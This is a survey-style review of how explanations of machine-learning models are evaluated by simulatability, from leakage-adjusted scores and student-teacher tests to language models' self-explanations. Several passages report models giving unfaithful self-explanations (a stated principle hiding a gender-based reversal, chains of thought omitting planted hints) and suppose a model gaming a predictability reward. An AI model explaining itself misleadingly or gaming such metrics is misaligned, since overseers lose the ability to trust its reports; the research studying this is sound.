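*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) evaluates explanations that a model writes in ordinary language. Earlier researchers had mostly scored such explanations by how closely their wording matched human-written ones. This can reward the wrong explanation. If the correct answer is A and the model picks B, an explanation that argues for A will look more like the human one, even though it does not support the model's choice.

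Hase and colleagues measured simulatability using T5, a small language model, as the simulator. They couldn't just discard explanations that revealed the answer, a problem known as label leakage, because a good reason for an answer usually reveals it. Using the simulator, they estimated that 85 per cent of the human-written explanations in one dataset and 97 per cent in the other leaked the answer.

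They trained T5 to predict the task model's outputs and sometimes hid the input or the explanation during training, so that it learned to use both. For each test item, T5 then made three predictions: from the explanation alone, from the input alone, and from the two together. If it was right from the explanation alone, the item went into the leaking group. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is the average gain in each group, averaged over the two groups:

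$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right), \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{group } k}\left(c_i^{\text{both}} - c_i^{\text{input}}\right)$$

Group 1 contains the $n_1$ leaking items, and group 0 contains the other $n_0$ items. Each $c_i$ is 1 if the simulator predicted item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a simulator predicts our loan classifier's output on four applications:

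| Explanation | Leaks the output? | Application alone | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This should be rejected" | Yes | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| "The debt is far too high" | Yes | Right | Right | 0 |
| "Income easily covers repayment" | Yes | Right | Right | 0 |
| "The work is seasonal" | No | Wrong | Right | 1 |

The leaking group has an average gain of 1/3 and the other group a gain of 1, so LAS is 2/3. The ordinary simulatability gain would be 1/2.

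The adjustment changed the results a lot. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, T5 predicted 92.3 per cent of the answers with explanations from a model that wrote them after choosing its answer, and 90.1 per cent with human explanations. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points, against 14.7 for the human ones. The best of the four models tested reached 10.3.

Three of the researchers then predicted the outputs themselves on 600 items, giving 1,800 separate answers. Their results correlated more strongly with T5's on which explanations leaked (rank correlation .53) than on which ones helped (.29). On 159 of the items, the explanation had turned a wrong prediction by T5 into a right one. It did the same for the researchers on only 50 of these. On the others, they could often already predict the output from the input alone. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations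 were not correlated with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

### Explanations only during training

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) objected that LAS can still reward empty explanations. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, half the score depends on that one explanation. The first line of the table above shows a related problem. An explanation that only states the output still earns a full point whenever the simulator would otherwise have been wrong.

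Their alternative resembles Hase and Bansal's forward test, but with networks in place of people. The "teacher" network classified film reviews with 93.5 per cent accuracy. A "student" network learned to imitate it from 1,000 or more reviews labelled with the teacher's outputs. Some students also received explanations that marked the top 10 per cent of words in each training review. The researchers either pushed the student's attention towards the marked words or trained it to predict the marks as well as the output. They tested every student on new reviews with no words marked.

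One trivial explanation, included to check for cheating, marked the first tenth of the words in a positive review and the second tenth in a negative one. A student that saw these marks during a test could get a perfect score without reading the review. In one typical comparison, students trained with the marks but tested without them matched the teacher on 82.8 per cent of new reviews, compared with 91.5 per cent for students trained without explanations. Withholding the marks during tests did not always remove their benefit, however. When trained on 4,000 reviews, one older type of network scored 77.4 per cent with the trivial marks and 71.1 per cent without explanations. Marking randomly chosen words raised its score to 75.8 per cent, so an improvement in that student need not come from anything the explanation conveyed.

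The best explanations were attention weights, which the teacher uses to decide how much each word draws on the others. They raised the student's score from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent. LIME made almost no difference, with the student scoring 91.3 per cent. Yet LIME ranked first of all the methods on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two faithfulness scores calculated by deleting words from the text. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME has an advantage on those scores because it is fitted to texts with words removed.

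The gains also depended on how many examples the student had. In a second task, where the teacher answered questions about a passage, explanations added 7.9 points when the student had 250 examples, 2.9 points with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000. A program with enough examples can learn the teacher's behaviour without explanations.

Pruthi and colleagues tried the same design with 30 crowd workers, who read 40 reviews with marked words and then predicted the teacher's output on 20 reviews without marks. Half of the teacher's outputs were wrong. Workers scored 69 per cent after seeing words marked using attention weights, 68 per cent with LIME and 75 per cent with random words, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With ten people in each group, the study could not have detected gains as small as those of the student models, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the ranking.

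### Training a program on what the user would see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond predicting a model's outputs. Its method, SimEvals, trains a program on what a participant would see in a planned study and the correct answers to the study's questions. If the program does much better with one explanation than with another, the first is the better one to test with people.

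They compared programs and people on three tasks, two of which they ran as new experiments with 20 crowd workers in each condition. In one, a counterfactual task, participants judged whether a model's output would go up if one feature increased. In the other, participants judged whether a model had learned from faulty data, in which the average age replaced the true age of some high earners. The table gives accuracy for the programs with the most data. GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its curves serve as the explanation.

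| | Counterfactual: program | Counterfactual: people | Faulty data: program | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Whenever the program did far better with one explanation than another, people also did significantly better with it. LIME was the best explanation for one task and the worst for the other. Its weights approximate how the output changes when a feature changes, which is what the counterfactual question is about. A positive SHAP score means only that the feature's present value raises the output, and increasing the feature further might lower it.

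People still benefited much less from the explanations than the programs did. On the faulty data, a program with LIME was right three times in four, while people with LIME did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues warn that a program's accuracy does not measure how useful an explanation is to a person, and that small differences between programs may not carry over to people.

Their third comparison is weaker than it looks. For forward simulation, they trained programs on the income data and compared the results with Hase and Bansal's human results. The order was the same, with LIME first, Anchor second and no explanation last. But the programs were given an explanation of the case they were predicting, and with LIME they eventually reached 100 per cent, perhaps because the explanation revealed the output. Hase and Bansal's participants saw no explanations while making forward predictions.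 The human figures also appear to combine results from the forward and counterfactual tests, so the programs and the people were not doing the same task.

### The fraud analysts' simulators

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* applied SimEvals to the later of the two experiments with the retailer's analysts. The researchers trained programs on 1,000 payments and tested them on the 500 that the analysts had reviewed with each explanation. Regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, was as follows:

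| | Fraud model alone | SimEvals program | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

As with the analysts, no explanation significantly improved the programs' results compared with the score alone. The researchers take this as initial evidence that SimEvals could have saved the retailer some effort. The evidence is modest, because two small experiments can both fail to show an effect for unrelated reasons. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the program without explanations ran from 4.7 to 12.7 per cent, wide enough that a large benefit could have gone undetected.

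Each explanation also came with a different set of payments, and the first column shows that the fraud model by itself lost the most money on the LIME set. LIME's poor results for the programs, and perhaps also for the analysts, may be partly because its payments were harder.

The researchers also worried that a program might apply a cut-off to the fraud score and ignore the explanation. They ruled this out because every program with explanations had lower regret than the fraud model. But the program without explanations also improved on the fraud model, so the improvement could have come from the payment data, which all the programs had. The programs agreed with the analysts on the overall result, but their outputs predicted the analysts' decisions on individual payments no better than the fraud score did.

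### Language models as simulators

A SimEvals program has to learn each task from scratch, but a large language model can start predicting after reading the same instructions and examples as a person. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used one to score descriptions of individual neurons in another language model. The simulator read a description and predicted when the neuron would be active, and the score depended on how well its predictions matched the neuron's real activity. Later researchers adopted the practice of having a language model write such descriptions, but the descriptions have not always helped. When Poché and colleagues tried this for patterns of activity inside text classifiers, a simulator usually predicted the classifiers better from a plain list of the words that activated each pattern most than from the descriptions.

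These patterns are called concepts. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to compare ways of finding them. Poché, who led that work, also led the 2026 replication that found problems with *ConSim*. In one of the datasets, classifiers guess people's occupations from short biographies. A concept explanation might show that a pattern associated with the words "teeth" and "dentistry" counts towards "dentist".

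In the procedure Poché and colleagues describe, the simulator reads a task description and 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without concepts. It then predicts the outputs on 20 new texts, which never come with explanations. The classifier is wrong about half of the 40 texts. The design therefore has most of the controls from 2020. Its rankings of methods were consistent across datasets, classifiers and simulators. Three ways of finding concepts did better than no explanation, and two did worse.

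The replication used different classifiers and a different main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, and found broadly the same ranking. It also added feature attributions and explanations in ordinary language. But when the simulator could see the class names, no kind of explanation made much difference. With Qwen, the gains from concepts and attributions were statistically significant but small. Two other simulators gave similar results, while a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern.

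### Solving the task instead of simulating the classifier

Poché and colleagues suspected that the simulators were mostly classifying the texts themselves. Part of their evidence is that a simulator given no explanations or examples scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, and so shared at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. The simulator had seen none of the classifier's outputs, so it must have made the same errors independently. Perhaps both misread the same ambiguous texts, or both were right and the dataset's label was wrong.

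On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the correct answer nearly every time, with or without explanations. The balanced test keeps such a simulator's score low, but does not make it use the explanations.

Changing the explanations' content often had little effect either. For a classifier that chose between dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described a concept related to "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty" as a concept that counted against "dentist". The simulator averaged 71.2 per cent with both. Its score generally fell when it was told to reproduce the classifier's output even if its own answer differed.

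This does not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have contained little new information. Poché and colleagues call the shortcut a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. In those cases, the simulator's own judgement was less reliable.

### Hiding the names of the classes

*ConSim* had already addressed part of this problem with tests that replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Without the examples or the explanations, a simulator can't tell what these labels stand for and has to guess.

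Poché and colleagues showed that this opens a second shortcut. They invented an explanation method whose only concepts are the names of the classes. It links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon", for example, which gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. With the class names hidden, this method beat every real one. Once the simulator had the meaning of each label, it could go back to classifying the texts itself.

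Leaving explanations off the test items can't prevent this kind of leakage, because the explanations reveal what the labels mean and the simulator can apply that knowledge to every new text. The control worked in Hase and Bansal's forward test because an explanation there could leak only the output it came with. Removing the word "surgeon" from the explanations wouldn't help much, because "scalpel" and "operating theatre" would also reveal the label. A real method that found exactly the concepts the classifier uses might also reveal the labels, and the score could not show how much of the method's success came from that.

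Poché and colleagues recommend including their deliberately empty method in any test with hidden names, so that a real method has something to beat. They also recommend:

- testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong
- choosing new or difficult tasks that a language model can't already solve
- using several simulators, preferably capable ones, and reporting each one's results
- repeating the test on enough samples, and reporting the size of each effect as well as its significance.

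The first recommendation has a limit. If a two-class test contained only errors, a simulator that detected this could score 100 per cent by always giving the wrong answer.

All the simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning step by step. A more capable model might follow explanations more closely, but it might also be better at the task itself and need them even less.

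### Does a simulator's score predict what helps people?

The best evidence that programs can stand in for human participants comes from the SimEvals experiments and from *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024). Nofshin and colleagues built human limitations into their simulator, a decision tree that was limited to two successive splits and rounded every number to one significant figure. One version could use only the two largest weights in an explanation, like a person who finds the full list too much.

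They also compared properties of explanations instead of named methods. For example, a loan model's output might generally rise with income but fluctuate along the way. A faithful explanation at one income describes the local slope, which may be downward. A robust explanation, one that changes little between similar applicants, describes the general rise. The robust explanation is more useful to an applicant who wants to know how a much higher income would affect the output.

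The simulator indicated that robustness would matter most for such counterfactual questions, while faithfulness would matter for forward simulation and for detecting whether a model had used a forbidden feature. Nofshin and colleagues then ran a study with real users and report that it confirmed all their predictions.

However, they had designed the models to make the properties conflict, and they selected test questions that the simulator answered correctly with the favoured explanation and incorrectly with others. Their study shows that a simulator can find cases where one explanation helps people more than another, but not how often it would be right about ordinary cases. The simulator's decisions also matched those of the best-performing participants most closely, so it may be a poor guide to what would help everyone else.

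A simulator can establish that an explanation contains information about the answer, provided that the test rules out shortcuts, but not that people would find that information or want to use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a study in which people checked an AI's verdicts on factual claims and generally regarded the evidence itself as the most reliable source. A program has no such preference unless someone builds it in. It also doesn't become more confident because an explanation is well written, so measuring its accuracy won't reveal overreliance in people.

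A poor score is also hard to interpret. The program may be the wrong kind to extract the information in the explanation, or the explanation may help people only by highlighting something they would overlook and a program wouldn't, such as the debt line on a loan application.

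## Language models' explanations of their own answers

A classifier needs a separate method to explain its outputs, but anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer. The model's reply is called a self-explanation. For example, a model that recommends rejecting a loan might write that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. Language models write fluent self-explanations even when these don't reflect what determined the answer, so researchers test whether they help an observer predict the model's other answers. Self-explanations have helped observers predict yes-or-no decisions about a person described by a few facts, but not surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations. When the observers were people rather than programs, their confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

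### The hummingbird and the pea

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to self-explanations. Suppose a model answers "yes" when someone asks whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also answers "yes" about penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation has given the reader a wrong idea of the model. The researchers used language models to write many follow-up questions of this kind, and calculated two scores:

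$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{follow-ups where the reader's inference matches the model's answer}}{\text{follow-ups the reader can answer from the explanation}}$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of those follow-ups}$$

Measuring precision alone would favour narrow explanations. "Eagles can fly because eagles have strong wings" supports few inferences about anything except eagles, so it could have perfect precision but low generality.

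It is not always clear what a reader can infer from an explanation. In another of their examples, a model reasons that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram, so the bird is heavier. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation gives the model's figure for the pea but not for the bill. A reader may therefore mispredict the model's answer only because their figure for the bill differs from the model's.

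Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that explanations from models such as GPT-4 had low precision, and that their precision did not correlate with their plausibility. They warned that training models to write explanations people approve of may therefore not make them more precise. However, they did not include a baseline without explanations.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added a baseline and used follow-ups closer to the original question. Their test has four steps:

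1. The model under test reads a short description, such as a patient's age and test results, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it.
2. The researchers choose a similar record from the same dataset, usually one that differs in one or two facts.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the answer to the original one. It predicts the other answer, once without the explanation and once with it.
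4. The model under test answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

They report the result as normalised simulatability gain (NSG), which divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without them}}{1 - \text{accuracy without them}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.83, NSG is 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. The same 8-point rise from 0.60 would give an NSG of 0.20.

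The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The questions were about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, employees who might resign, customers' responses to a bank's marketing, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five language models were the predictors. NSG was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The table shows five of the 18 models, with accuracy averaged over the predictors.

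| Model under test | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Mayne and colleagues found that larger Qwen models wrote more useful explanations, but they found no clear effect of size among the commercial models. The subject mattered more than size, with an average NSG of 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for the self-driving car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4 per cent.

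Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 91 per cent. The explanations reached 35 per cent, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

### Would any explanation have helped?

Without an explanation, the predictors often wrongly predicted that a small change in the facts would change the answer. Part of the gain came from reducing this error. Among pairs where the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B, one of the predictors, made the error on 38.8 per cent without the explanation and 20.4 per cent with it. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of explanations. But any text that argues firmly for the original answer might lead a predictor to predict that answer again, whether or not it gives the model's real reason.

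Explanations may even have made real changes in answers harder to spot. If the models under test changed their answers on a quarter of the pairs, the 18.4-point fall in Qwen3-32B's error rate on the other three-quarters would have raised its overall accuracy by 13.8 points. Its accuracy rose by only 11.9 points, so it would have to have done worse where the answer changed. The same conclusion holds for any share of changed answers below about 35 per cent. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate predictor, it holds only below about 11 per cent, so stronger predictors may have avoided the problem.

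Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would work as well as a model's own. They replaced each self-explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations had higher NSG for all five model families, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5).

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon resign. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she had joined less than two years earlier, while Sonnet emphasised her low salary given her age and degree. In the follow-up, she had a postgraduate degree and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' follow-up answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when they read the other model's.

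The example shows what a self-explanation can add, but on average self-explanations helped only slightly more than other models' explanations. For GPT-5, NSG was 35.9 per cent with self-explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations. Across the five families, other models' explanations produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain from self-explanations.

### The self-driving car

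In one of the dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail. It can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2's answer was to continue, and its explanation was that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people outside the car, even if they are crossing illegally.

With the genders swapped, continuing would kill four women in the car, and swerving would kill four men on the crossing. GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue. Both of its choices spared the women, but the explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have produced a reversal. If the answers are typical, though, the models did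 not base them on the principle of avoiding a swerve.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the follow-up wrong after reading it. They report that 5 to 15 per cent of explanations meet this definition, depending on the model. The label is too strong for some of these cases, because the definition does not require any predictor to have been right without the explanation, and some follow-ups may be hard to predict whatever the model writes.

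In the income questions, the failures were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues think the models were mostly struggling to describe how they used relevant facts, rather than hiding social bias.

### Explaining surprising behaviour

Results were much less encouraging on a less orderly task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations with chatbots. They had a language model edit the prompt in each case and collect new responses to see whether the behaviour changed.

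Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. When an investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on what "max" and "min" usually mean instead of working through the arithmetic.

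To test self-explanations, Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their behaviour in such cases. Five other language models then read the conversations and predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. The self-explanations did not improve these predictions.

The researchers also trained both Qwen models on tens of thousands of reports from earlier investigations, each listing the causes of a behaviour and the edits that had revealed them. After training, the models' self-explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, but these were often wrong. A strong simulator could often predict the result from the conversation alone, so relying on a wrong claim was more likely to turn a correct prediction into an incorrect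 one.

Qwen3-8B was in both studies, so differences between the models tested can't easily explain why the results differ from Mayne and colleagues'. Its explanations had an NSG of 29 per cent on the short descriptions but gave no benefit on the conversations. Karvonen and colleagues had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, which may have mattered, but differences between the tasks probably mattered more.

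Each patient's description contained at most 13 facts, and the model had instructions to discuss the risk factors and list the most important. The follow-up changed one or two of the facts, so the explanation was likely to mention whatever changed. But a conversation can contain hundreds of details, and an explanation may never mention the phrase that an investigator edits.

Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected. General knowledge about heart disease will often explain a model's diagnosis, and the model can repeat that knowledge. General knowledge is much less useful for explaining why a model misread a line of code. Mayne and colleagues' results partly fit this account. When they tested two models on questions about social stereotypes, which did not come from tables of facts, NSG was only 9.4 and 2.9 per cent.

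### People became more confident than accurate

All the predictors in these two studies were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, also tested 28 people. They saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

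Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which may well be due to chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and language models.

Some participants' comments show how an explanation could mislead them. One person read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than some other jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. That person changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, because the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer to the follow-up question.

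Language models gained far more from the explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models first had to decide whether they could infer the answer at all. On one type of question, the weaker model scored only 40.5 per cent without explanations, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, which suggests that declining to guess counted as an error. So some of the gain may have come from the models being more willing to guess. On the items that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so its gains are weak evidence about what would help people.

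A study's conclusion about explanations can also depend on how researchers choose the follow-ups. Here, people gained 6 points when the new version added background information, but nothing on average when a language model wrote the follow-up without a fixed rule.

### Step-by-step reasoning and highlighted sentences

A language model can explain its answer after giving it, or write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026, compared both kinds of explanation with feature attributions put into words.

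Three models answered questions about short passages, or replied that the passage contained no answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of its predictions that exactly matched the three models' answers.

| Explanation | Gain across the three models, in points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
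| Most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Quoting a sentence in a rigid template helped much more than rewriting the attribution as smooth prose. The rewriting model was instructed to write one concise sentence, so it may have dropped useful details. Single words helped little, perhaps because the predictor couldn't infer why they mattered.

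The chains of thought may have helped partly by answering the follow-up question. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the chain of thought, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5 mini had guessed a date, but after reading the chain of thought it correctly predicted that the model would find no answer. It could have noticed the mismatch by reading the passage more carefully, without learning anything about the model.

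A further test supports this interpretation. Llama 3's chains of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points and about the other two models by an average of 18.2, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over to models that had not written the reasoning. The paper concludes that most of the benefit came from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

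The order in the table doesn't hold for every task. For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues found that a short explanation written for the user helped more than the full reasoning, which was about five times as long. The January study found little difference between a chain of thought and an explanation given afterwards. A long chain of thought may help when a follow-up concerns the same passage, but it may make the important facts harder to find when the predictor needs to know how a model weighs a patient's symptoms.

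### Training models to write predictive explanations

If good explanations help an observer predict a model, developers could reward a model for writing them. Hase and Potts (2026) tried this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In some tests, they planted a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". A faithful chain of thought should mention the hint when it changes the answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the training produced a 35-point improvement on questions with planted hints, but only a 2-point improvement on more general benchmark questions.

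Planted hints make the problem much easier, because there is one known influence to mention. A model can learn to report professors' opinions without learning to report whatever else affects its answers. The 35-point improvement could be useful for detecting reliance on hints, but it is a poor estimate of how well the model explains itself in general.

Training can change how a model explains its answers without making the explanations more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain many kinds of behaviour, then tested it on moral judgements where the user first gave an opinion. Before training, the model attributed its verdict to the user's opinion about 1 per cent of the time. After training, it did so in 84 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 82 per cent of cases where it had not. The larger Qwen model learned to distinguish the two kinds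 of case somewhat better, at 61 and 31 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a training target. The score would then be harder to interpret, because a model could raise it by, for example, learning to write in a style that persuades one particular simulator. The trained Qwen models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, so a developer who tested only weak simulators would have seen only an improvement.

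A model might also change its decisions to fit simple explanations. Suppose a lender rewards a model whenever an observer can predict its recommendations. The model could start rejecting everyone with debts above 15,000 and explain that this is its rule. The explanation would be faithful and highly predictive, but the model's decisions would be cruder. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, they tried to prevent such changes by adding a penalty for altering its ordinary responses. The penalty kept those responses almost the same but did not improve the model's predictions.

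NSG could remain informative during training if developers also measured it with simulators and question types not used in the reward. Tests with people would be especially useful because language models' predictions matched people's poorly. Developers would also need to check that the model's decisions had not become worse.

### Is better prediction evidence of faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues argue that faithful explanations should help an observer predict a model's behaviour on related inputs. They treat NSG as a measure of faithfulness, with a value of 1 for perfectly faithful explanations. But an unfaithful explanation can also improve prediction. It might contain useful facts about the task, or lead the observer to expect the model to repeat its answer.

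They compare their approach with LIME and SHAP, which also aim to predict a model's outputs. But an explanation can match the outputs and still be unfaithful. One example is the set of misleading bail rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students.

Mayne and colleagues use real records to avoid unrealistic edits, such as promoting an entry-level employee to executive while leaving his salary very low. But that edit would help show whether the model relies on his position or his salary. If the two nearly always change together in the test, an explanation that names the wrong one can still lead to correct predictions, and using real records makes this problem harder to rule out.

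The best evidence for faithfulness in their study is that self-explanations have an advantage over explanations from other models. They attribute this to privileged access, meaning information about its own decision-making that a model has and an outside observer can't get. The advantage could also have a simpler cause. A model that generally treats new employees as likely to resign will tend both to predict this and to mention it in its explanations, even without any record of how it reached a particular answer. The other models had matched it on only one answer, so they had little information about its general tendencies.

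Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 24,000 or so examples to predict how edits would change Qwen's behaviour, then did the same for Llama's behaviour. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. This is evidence against privileged access in their task, though an earlier study with the same two models did find it when the examples contained planted hints. The models in the new experiment answered yes or no instead of writing explanations, so the result doesn't directly overturn Mayne and colleagues' finding.

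An explanation may still be faithful even if it doesn't help an observer predict the model's choices. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily. This may have been true, but an observer couldn't use it to predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge such an explanation with their test unless they ask the model the same question many times.

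Karvonen and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits to Gemma's prompts no better with three tools that read a model's internal activity than it did from the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

Individual counterfactual tests can give clearer evidence than an average gain, especially evidence against an explanation. When Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. Moving the show from first to last in the list reduced this to 4 of 30 responses. The show's popularity hadn't changed, so it can't have been the main reason for the choice.

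A positive NSG supports the weaker conclusion that a model's explanations, on average, help a particular observer predict the model's behavior. A loan officer who reads a single explanation can't tell from this average whether the explanation gives the real reason for a rejection, or whether changing the applicant's gender would have reversed the decision.
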